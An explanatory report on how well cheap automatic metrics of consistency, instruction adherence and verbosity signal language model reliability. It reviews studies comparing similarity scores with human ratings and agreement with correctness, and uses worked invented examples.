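# Simple Metrics of Consistency, Adherence and Verbosity as Signals of Language Model Reliability

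## What simple metrics measure and what reliability means

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies build customer-service bots, search assistants and coding tools on such models, and before they release one they want to know how far they can rely on it. They often start with simple metrics, which are scores that a computer can calculate easily and automatically from the model's outputs. Consistency metrics measure how alike a model's outputs are when someone repeats or rewords the same request. Adherence metrics measure how far an output follows the explicit instructions in the request. Verbosity metrics measure how long the output is, or how much longer it is than the task needs. Developers can calculate all of these without knowing the right answer, which makes them easy to use but also raises the question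 of how well they indicate reliability.

### Why the same request gets different answers

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running it usually picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

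Language models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

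The answers differ because computers round as they add, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Other people's traffic can therefore change the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts differ from that point on. When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten calculations are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

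Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of the birthplace were correct, and removing the variation did not make the answer more accurate. If the most probable token had been wrong, the repaired server would have repeated the error 1,000 times.

### Why teams use cheap scores

The obvious way to judge answers is to have knowledgeable people read them. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) say the main reason this isn't always done is cost. They add that human graders make mistakes and have biases too, particularly on complex questions such as factual accuracy.

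When a product changes every day, the speed of testing matters as much as its cost. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how the storage company Dropbox tested Dash, its AI search assistant. Each time an engineer proposed a change, the team ran about 150 test questions through automatic scorers and had results in under ten minutes. People reviewed only 5–10% of the test suite for each release. In *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, the AI company Anthropic advises developers to choose many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few that experts grade by hand.

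### How to compute each one

The same Anthropic guide describes a basic way to measure consistency. A tester asks a bot one question in several wordings. A small second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls towards 0 as the texts have less in common. The consistency score is the average similarity.

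The guide's sample code, however, averages the full table of similarities, including each answer's similarity to itself, which is always 1. If three answers have a similarity of 0.70 for every pair, the average over pairs is 0.70. But the table has nine entries and three of them are 1s, so the code returns (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.70) / 9 = 0.80. With only two answers, it would return 0.85. The guide's example data mixes groups of three wordings with groups of two, so part of any difference between their scores comes from the number of wordings.

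For short answers, an easier measure is answer agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer. If four out of five samples give "30 days", answer agreement is 0.8. Researchers often call this self-consistency.

Adherence is the fraction of a request's instructions that an answer follows. If a user asks for one paragraph, fewer than 50 words and no exclamation marks, a 60-word answer that meets the other two requirements has an adherence of 2/3. Under a stricter version, an answer gets credit only if it follows every instruction.

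A word count can measure verbosity. To measure excess length, a developer can divide the count by the length of an adequate answer, so a 120-word answer where 40 words would be adequate has a ratio of 3. Someone has to judge what is adequate, so this measure isn't fully automatic. A word count can also check adherence when the request states a limit. Eugene Yan (2024), in *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work*, recommends this check for push notifications and other places where space is short.

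### Four things that "reliable" can mean

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts a definition from engineering, under which a reliable AI system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated conditions, with evidence that it does so. For a language model, reliability is the degree to which people can count on it for correct, acceptable results across runs, wordings and conditions. In ordinary use, the word covers four properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

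One meaning of reliability is that the model repeats itself, which it can do without succeeding. A formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The paper studies agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, call the share of successful runs p, and score the task's consistency as (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds in 80% of runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure consistency separately from accuracy, but anyone who reads the score alone could mistake an agent that always fails for one that always succeeds.

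Correctness is a separate property, usually measured by average accuracy. A model that gets 80% on a test may fail the same fifth of the questions every time or a random fifth on each run. The first pattern is much easier to plan around, but average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

A model's accuracy may also drop when requests are reworded. A customer who writes "end my plan" should get the same service as one who writes "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on reworded requests by accuracy on the originals and cap the result at 1. A drop from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. A model that gets 20% on both versions scores 1, so this score too should be read alongside accuracy.

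The last property, repeatability, is whether a test gives the same result twice, and it describes the measurement rather than the model. A word counter gives the same count for the same text every time. An AI judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, may not, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of such graders. Results also vary more when samples are small. A bot that is right 80% of the time will get a perfect score on about a third of five-question tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and its developers may well conclude from such a score that it never errs.

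### Validity

A perfectly repeatable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it stands for. A word count is a valid measure of length, but careful counting can't show whether it is also a valid measure of wasted words or error. Developers need outside evidence for that, such as correct answers or human ratings.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic requirements from the social sciences. Different measures of the same property should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and do so more strongly than with measures of other properties (discriminant validity). If a consistency score tracks answer length more closely than it tracks any other measure of consistency, it probably measures length. The paper also distinguishes two sources of error. Temporary circumstances,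 such as a test-taker's tiredness, cause measurement error, which repetition can average out. A confusingly worded question causes item-specific error, which recurs on every run.

Even published tests often lack evidence of validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and some of that evidence was thin, such as the designers' own suggestion that their tasks captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

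### An invented example: two bots

In an invented example, a shop that accepts returns for 30 days asks two bots, five times each, how long a customer has to return a jacket. It tells the bots to write the number in digits, name the Returns page and avoid bullet points.

Bot A gives the same short, tidy but wrong answer all five times: "You can return a jacket within 14 days; see our Returns page."

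Bot B words its answer differently each time, and its answers average 40 words. Four of the five answers correctly say 30 days, and the other says 60. Bot B passes 12 of 15 instruction checks. The 60-day answer fails two because it uses bullet points and leaves out the Returns page, and one of the correct answers fails one because it spells out "thirty".

The shop scores consistency as the average similarity between pairs of answers. It scores brevity as 20 divided by the average word count, capped at 1. Its composite score is the plain average of consistency, adherence and brevity.

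| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Adherence | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Brevity | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Composite score** | **1.00** | **0.63** |
| Correct answers | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Bot A wins by a wide margin. Changing the weights can't put Bot B ahead, because Bot A scores higher on every part of the composite. Even if correctness is added as a fourth part with equal weight, Bot A still wins by 0.75 to about 0.68, although it is always wrong and Bot B is usually right. Correctness would need more than 31% of the total weight for Bot B to come out ahead.

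Averaging lets politeness offset a wrong answer. In *AI Evals*, a guide drawn from their course for engineers and product managers, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar (2026) suggest instead using a "pass-all" rate, which counts an example only if it passes every check. If correctness is one of the checks, Bot A scores 0 out of 5 and Bot B scores 3. Researchers, including Rabanser and colleagues, also publish composite scores, so this weakness is not limited to office dashboards.

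### Three numbers for comparing a metric with the truth

Researchers who test a simple metric against human ratings or correct answers often report a Spearman correlation, an AUROC or a measure of calibration. The numbers below are also invented.

Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If a metric ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and human raters rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. Without ties, the correlation for n items is 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

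AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Suppose a developer suspects that longer answers are more likely to be wrong. Two wrong answers have 90 and 60 words, and three right ones have 70, 40 and 30. The wrong answer is longer in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a score that ranked every wrong answer above every right one would give 1.

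Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often its answers are correct. If a model is 80% confident in each of ten answers, eight of them should be right. If only six are, the gap is 20 percentage points. A common summary measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

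### Ranking models and flagging answers

A metric can rank models well and still be useless for detecting individual bad answers. For example, three models might have average answer agreement of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and accuracy of 90%, 70% and 50%. The two rankings are identical, so their Spearman correlation is 1. But if agreement within each model is the same for right and wrong answers, the metric's AUROC within each model is 0.5. A team could then use the metric to choose a model, but not to identify doubtful answers and withhold them from customers.

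The reverse also happens. Each model's wrong answers may be longer than its right ones, even though the wordiest model is the most accurate. Length would then help flag a model's errors but mislead anyone who used it to rank the models.

Flagging also requires a threshold score that triggers intervention. Yan argues that no threshold works for text-similarity scores because the scores of good and bad outputs overlap too much. Even when a metric separates good and bad outputs fairly well, most of its flags can be wrong if errors are rare. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 are bad, and a metric catches 80% of the bad ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones. It flags 16 bad answers and 49 good ones, so about three out of four flagged answers are fine.

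### Alarm or false comfort

Practitioners disagree about whether to use ready-made metrics in real applications. Husain and Shankar argue against using them, at least as measures of quality, because they "create false confidence". Their example is an assistant for estate agents that might offer unavailable viewings or confuse one type of client with another. A similarity or verbosity score would not detect either error. They recommend that a team read its own product's outputs, list the ways the product fails and write a check for each. Yan likewise reports that most off-the-shelf tests "barely correlate" with how well an application performs.

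Early on, the Dropbox team ran quick checks with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, and with BERTScore and embedding similarity, which compare meaning. Kulkarni and colleagues say these checks caught cases in which the model drifted far off course. But some answers that cited no source got high ROUGE scores, and some with made-up file names got strong BERTScore results, so the team moved on to AI judges and pass-or-fail rules. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends metric scores for regression testing, which means checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work, but warns against relying solely on generic metrics.

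The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that an odd score is a reason to read the output. Husain and Shankar also let experienced teams use generic metrics to find outputs worth reading, such as unusually long conversations. The critics reject the inference from a good score to a good product, and the two bots suggest they are right, since checks of consistency, adherence and length would never flag Bot A. It is harder to tell from these accounts how useful odd scores are for finding bad answers. Husain and Shankar describe their advice as opinions about what usually works, and the Dropbox team does not report how many bad answers its quick checks caught or missed.

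## Similarity scores compared with people's sense of consistency

A consistency score is valid if it is high when readers would say a model's answers agree and low when they would say the answers differ. For years there was little evidence on whether scores met this standard. In an early check, *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2022), three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers to 100 questions. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University ran a much larger test in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, collecting ratings from 2,976 people. They tested whether the scores matched readers' judgments of consistency, not whether the answers were correct.

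### What the metrics compare

Wu and colleagues tested four ways of scoring how similar two texts are:

- BLEU calculates what share of one text's words and short phrases also appear in the other.
- ROUGE, designed for judging summaries, counts the words or phrases that two texts share, or finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order.
- BERTScore gives every token an embedding that depends on its context, matches it with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities.
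- Sentence embeddings compare the two texts as wholes, with a single cosine similarity. Wu and colleagues used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

Scores that count shared words miss paraphrases. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which mean much the same but share no words. Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better but can stay high when a small word reverses the meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence saying that grant funding "may be available" had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

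Raw scores also mean different things under different metrics. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), every model's average cosine similarity fell between 99.10% and 99.51%, while the same models' scores spanned 13 points on the version of ROUGE that counts single words. BERTScore was 83 to 85 out of 100 in that study, but only 12 to 18 between human reviews of scientific papers in *Beyond Imitation* (2026). An optional rescaling step in the BERTScore software may explain part of that gap. A threshold of 0.9 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which metric it applies to and how the score was computed. Spearman correlation, which Wu and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it compares only rankings.

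### From pairs of answers to a score for a prompt

All four metrics score pairs, so a developer with ten answers to one prompt has 45 numbers to combine. Wu and colleagues do this in two steps. If s(a, b) is the similarity of two answers and there are m answers, the consistency of answer i is its average similarity to the others:

C(answer i) = (sum of s(i, j) over every other answer j) / (m − 1)

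The consistency of the prompt is the average over its answers:

C(prompt) = (C(answer 1) + … + C(answer m)) / m

This is the same as averaging over all pairs, leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself. Anthropic's sample code includes those comparisons, which inflates the score.

Suppose a bot for the shop with the 30-day returns policy gives three answers:

- A: "You have 30 days to return it."
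- B: "Returns are accepted within 30 days."
- C: "You have 14 days to return it."

The table shows invented human ratings from 0 to 5 and a ROUGE score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. A and B share only "30" and "days", so their score is 2 × 2 / (7 + 6) = 0.31.

| Pair | Human rating | Rating divided by 5 | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
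| A and B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

With the human ratings, A scores (1.00 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.70, B also scores 0.70, and C scores 0.40, so the prompt's consistency is (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.60. With ROUGE, A scores 0.58, B 0.23 and C 0.51, and the prompt scores 0.44. C, which gives the wrong number of days, is the least consistent answer according to the human ratings. A developer who used ROUGE to discard the least consistent answer would keep C and discard B, which is correct but worded differently.

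The type of question also affects the score. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. Cosine similarity averaged 0.66 across all 28 pairs of runs. Answers to factual questions, such as the paper's publication reference, averaged 0.92, while descriptions of the data and sources averaged 0.75. A bot that answers mostly factual questions will therefore look more consistent than one that doesn't, even if both use the same model.

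### The Carnegie Mellon experiment

Wu and colleagues used 100 prompts. Half came from CoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each question refers to a short story. The other half were real user requests to chatbots from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. The researchers removed requests for more than 1,500 words and coding questions, whose answers ordinary raters might not understand, so the remaining requests are somewhat less demanding than real chatbot traffic.

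They divided the prompts among three small open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), and generated ten answers to each prompt at the default temperature. This gave 4,500 pairs of answers, and 2,938 remained after the researchers excluded pairs of identical texts. Each participant rated five pairs, each from a different prompt, and every pair got at least five ratings.

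The scale ran from 0, for completely dissimilar texts, to 5, for completely equivalent ones. The instructions gave an example for each level. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" illustrated a 2, because the sentences share details but are not equivalent.

In a side test, 20 people rated pairs of identical answers. Seventeen correctly gave a 5, but the others gave a 4, a 3 and a 0. To limit the effect of careless ratings, Wu and colleagues had five people rate each pair, dropped the highest and lowest ratings, and averaged the other three. They report moderate agreement among raters, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But they calculated this after dropping the extreme ratings, so agreement among all the raters was probably lower.

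### How closely the scores followed the ratings

Over all pairs, the four metrics had nearly the same Spearman correlation with the human ratings, from 0.71 to 0.75. The results for individual models and prompt sets varied much more.

| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Reading questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Real requests | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
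| Llama | Reading questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama | Real requests | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | Reading questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Real requests | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the correlation was lower on real requests than on reading questions. The exception was BLEU on Mistral's answers. USE did best overall but worst on both sets of Mistral's answers, so a team using Mistral would have done better with BERTScore. However, each result for a single model is based on roughly 17 prompts, so small differences between metrics may not appear with other prompts.

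Wu and colleagues don't know why real requests are harder, but they suggest that researchers' focus on artificial test sets may have contributed. Answer length could be another reason. Gemma and Llama answered the reading questions in about 19 tokens on average, while Mistral used 49. Llama's answers to real requests were about as long as Mistral's reading answers, at 46 tokens, and the correlations were similar (0.53 to 0.66 for Mistral and 0.60 to 0.70 for Llama). Perhaps the metrics work well on answers of a dozen words and worse on longer ones, whatever the source of the prompt.

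Identical answers may also have made the metrics look better. Nearly half of the pairs from Gemma and Llama were identical, compared with 11% of Mistral's. According to the paper, the researchers excluded identical pairs from further study, but they also calculated correlations over all 4,500 pairs. If that calculation included the identical pairs, they would have raised the correlations for Gemma and Llama, since any metric can detect two copies of the same text.

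The researchers then scored each answer by its average similarity to the other nine. At this level USE reached 0.80, and it was also the best of the existing metrics when they averaged again to get one score per prompt. But it was far off on some prompts. When Mistral answered "Write a recipe for a unique dessert", people rated the consistency of its answers at 0.30, while the USE score was 0.63. This may be because recipes for different desserts share a lot of vocabulary. For a reading question about what someone called Williams had become by winning, people rated Gemma's answers at 0.69, while the USE score was 0.42. Wu and colleagues chose these examples because the gaps were large, but the examples show that USE can score consistency too high or too low. A cut-off of 0.5 on the USE score would accept the dessert recipes and reject the answers about Williams, while the same cut-off on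 the human ratings would do the opposite.

### An ensemble fitted to the ratings

Comparing ten answers requires generating ten answers, which is expensive when a bot has many users. Wu and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of inconsistency in the numbers a model computes while writing a single answer. For each token they recorded four measures:

- the token's probability
- the negative logarithm of that probability
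- the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens
- a ratio that shows how far the leading candidate is ahead of its rivals

They then took the maximum, minimum, sum and average of each measure over the whole answer, which produced 16 signals. The best single signal, maximum entropy, had a correlation of 0.75 with the human consistency scores. A weighted sum of all 16, called an ensemble, reached about 0.82, slightly above the paper's 0.81 for USE in the same comparison.

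Wu and colleagues found the ensemble's weights by fitting it to the human ratings, an advantage USE did not have. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting on 90% of the answers, testing on the other 10%, and repeating until every answer has been tested. The test answers came from the same models and pool of prompts as the training answers. Wu and colleagues describe dividing the data by answer, not by prompt, and about a quarter of the 1,000 answers were repeats, so the ensemble may have been tested partly on texts that were also used to fit it.

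How well a fitted ensemble works on new data depends partly on the method. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, fitted several ensembles of similarity metrics and AI judges to human ratings of chatbot replies, then applied them unchanged to two other datasets. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.63 to 0.23 and 0.32 for a random forest, which is a flexible method, but only from 0.59 to 0.50 and 0.58 for a simple weighted sum. This is mildly encouraging for Wu and colleagues, whose ensemble is also a weighted sum, although it uses different signals. But on the original data, the weighted sum was barely better than plain embedding similarity, which had a correlation of 0.58 without fitting.

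The ensemble scored 1,000 answers in 0.0044 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for USE and 2,649 for BERTScore, and it doesn't need repeated answers. But it needs the model's token-level scores, which companies often keep private. A team that switched to a new model would also need new human ratings to check the weights.

### Whether 0.8 is good enough

Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should use human evaluation more widely because automatic consistency metrics are imperfect. If metric scores and human ratings together follow a bell-shaped distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 between them means that the metric puts two randomly chosen answers in the same order as people about 80% of the time. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 71% agreement, and guessing would give 50%.

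For some purposes, 80% is enough. A team that runs the same 150 prompts before and after a software change is comparing two averages, so many of the errors on individual prompts will cancel out unless they all go in the same direction. If an update made a bot give substantively different answers in mostly the same words, as with the desserts, USE could miss the change however many prompts the team used.

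In a later article, *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)*, Omer Akgul, one of the study's co-authors, suggests showing consistency on live dashboards and setting cut-offs below which a system discards an answer or passes it to a human analyst. He also advises checking the metric against human judgments from time to time and not relying on it alone when the stakes are high. Cut-offs are riskier than dashboards because they decide what happens to single answers. Sending an answer to an analyst unnecessarily wastes a few minutes, but letting one through because its score was high can do more damage, and the study does not show that a high score makes this safe.

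The metrics may also be closer to the achievable maximum than a correlation of 0.8 makes them appear, because human ratings are noisy and even a perfect metric could not match them exactly. Wu and colleagues don't report how well one panel of raters predicts another's scores, which would be the natural comparison. USE would be nearly as good as a second panel if two panels correlated at only 0.85, but clearly worse if they correlated at 0.95.

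However, 0.8 is probably too optimistic for many current products. The answers averaged only 53 tokens, and the models were small even by 2025 standards. Subasic and colleagues tested larger and newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. They asked each model for the next turn in conversations written by professional scriptwriters, and human annotators rated how closely its reply matched the content of the scriptwriter's. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.58 with these ratings, BERTScore 0.40 and ROUGE 0.34. The best AI judge had a correlation of only 0.40, so using a judge instead of embedding similarity would not have helped. The test compared a model's reply with a person's, not with the model's other replies, so it doesn't show how well the metrics would measure consistency in the same models.

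Wu and colleagues' recommendation is therefore sound for judging individual answers or trying a metric on a new kind of task, but it is a less convincing argument against using similarity scores to detect that something has changed.

### Frontier models compared with expert answers

Automatic similarity scores seem to match human judgments much less closely in a study of leading commercial models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, on 62 questions ranging from mathematics to professional knowledge. They report that the scores explained less than 2% of the variation in human judgments.

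The study mainly measures how faithfully a model's answer matches a single reference answer written by experts, rather than how the model's answers change, although its title uses the word "drift". Each of 47 participants put every question to every model, removed the model names, and rated each answer from 1 to 5 against the reference. Participants may have recognised some of the models because they had collected the answers themselves. The researchers converted each rating into a deviation, (5 − rating) / 4, so a perfect match scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores 1.

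The reported correlation between overall similarity to the reference and deviation was +0.13. Since a high deviation is bad, answers more similar to the reference got slightly worse ratings. The correlation for semantic similarity alone was +0.128.

Another analysis in the same paper contradicts that sign. It found that the two best-rated models, Claude and Gemini, were semantically closer to the references than the other eight were on average, and that after accounting for this difference between the groups, greater semantic similarity went with lower deviation. If both findings are right, the overall correlation for semantic similarity must be negative. The link looks weak either way, but its direction is unclear from the paper.

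Aledhari and colleagues also report that Claude and ChatGPT were 33.5 percentage points apart in human-rated deviation but only 1.2 points apart in automatic similarity. They call this a 28-fold compression, but the two scales have different units, so the ratio means little. Semantic similarity ranked Claude first and Gemini second, although Gemini led the third-placed model by only 0.817 to 0.815.

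The human ratings are hard to interpret. Eight of the ten models had average deviations of 78–81%, equivalent to ratings of about 1.8 or 1.9 out of 5. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer could get a low rating because it differed from the single reference. The eight models' ratings were also so close together near the bottom of the scale that a similarity metric had few differences among them to detect.

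None of this contradicts the results from Wu and colleagues, who asked whether two answers from the same model mean the same thing. The drift study's closest equivalent is self-similarity, which measures how much each model's answers resembled one another. Its correlation with deviation was −0.12, so more consistent answers got slightly better ratings. The link was weak. DeepSeek's self-similarity of 0.825 was the third highest of the ten models, behind Claude's 0.846 and Gemini's 0.845, but its deviation of 80.5% was tied for the worst.

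## Whether repeated agreement predicts correct answers

Researchers can most easily study whether consistent answers are also correct by using questions with one right answer, because they can check the repeated answers against an answer key.

### Voting over sampled answers

Interest in agreement grew out of a method for raising accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions to each question and took the most common final answer. This is usually called majority voting, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. One question was about the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM model answered 40 miles when it always chose the most likely token, but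 two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25 miles, through different reasoning.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions all lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. They found that answers with more votes were more often right, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model has low confidence.

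Agreement is harder to use as a confidence score than for voting, because the score must distinguish questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. Suppose every sample gives either the right answer or the same wrong one, and each has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote among five independent samples is then right about 68% of the time. If each sample has only a 40% chance, the vote is right about 32% of the time, and adding samples lowers that further. With many samples, agreement will be close to 60% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the majority answer is right.

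### Grouping answers by meaning

Voting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for sentences, which can say the same thing in different words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy to deal with this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it on several families of models. It has three steps:

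1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges in the context of the question.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings.

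Bot B, from the invented shop example, gave five differently worded answers, four saying 30 days and one saying 60. Its semantic entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 5 = 1.61, the maximum for five answers, and Bot B would appear to be guessing. Bot A answered 14 days every time, so its semantic entropy is 0, the best possible score, even though every answer was wrong.

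The grouping can also separate answers that agree. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Grouping may matter less when answers are very short. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on short factual questions and found that agreement in meaning had an average AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.791 for agreement in exact wording. The model's confidence in the first token of a single answer did slightly better, at 0.820, and took about an eleventh of the computation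 needed to generate the samples. Like Wu and colleagues' ensemble, this method requires the model's token probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, where the model's answer changes with the random choices made in generating it. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024). Agreement is therefore a weaker sign of a correct answer when more of a model's errors are consistent.

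### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) audited 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, and found that consistent errors were common on difficult questions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers as an assignment, each sampling 50 answers per question at temperature 1.

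For every set of 50 answers, Ding calculated two numbers:

- Agreement, C, is the number of votes for the most common answer divided by 50.
- Majority correctness, M, is 1 if the most common answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If 42 of the 50 samples choose option B, C is 0.84. M is 1 if the answer key says B and 0 otherwise.

Ding compared C with M in twelve combinations of model, prompt style and test. All the Spearman correlations were positive but modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. They could not realistically reach 1, because M has only two values. Even a C that separated right from wrong perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.87 if half the majority answers were right and no two values of C were tied. The correlations were mostly higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), perhaps because samples are less likely to agree by accident when there are a thousand possible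 answers.

The table shows what high agreement was worth on GPQA. The last column is calculated from Ding's rounded figures, so it is approximate.

| Model | Majority wrong, all sets | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong in those sets | Majority wrong in the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
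| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval: 40% to 56%). Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so high agreement barely helped predict whether an answer was correct. High agreement was more informative for mini with step-by-step reasoning, whose error rate was 42% overall and 28% when agreement was high.

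The gap between GPT-4.1's 48% error rate and mini's 28% reflects a difference in prompts as well as models, because GPT-4.1 was not asked to reason step by step. Comparisons that change only the prompt or only the model show smaller gaps. Among high-agreement sets, step-by-step reasoning reduced mini's error rate from 39% to 28% in the group of runs that tested it. In the group that compared the two models without such reasoning, the error rate was 36% for mini and 48% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 might also have done better with step-by-step reasoning, but the audit did not test this.

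Choosing between GPT-4.1 and mini on consistency alone would have favored GPT-4.1, although it was slightly less accurate on these questions. Its average agreement was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for mini.

### Why samples agree on a wrong answer

A model may have learned a misconception that most of its samples repeat. On 28% of GPQA questions, every runner who tested GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of the samples correct, though often only two or three runners tested a question. Ding warns that some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so a few of these errors may not be the model's.

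Some agreement comes from the position of the options. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, and put the options in two new random orders. A model that knows the answer should choose the same option text even when its letter changes. Mini's majority answer had the same text across the different orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% or 16% of the time, whichever option was there.

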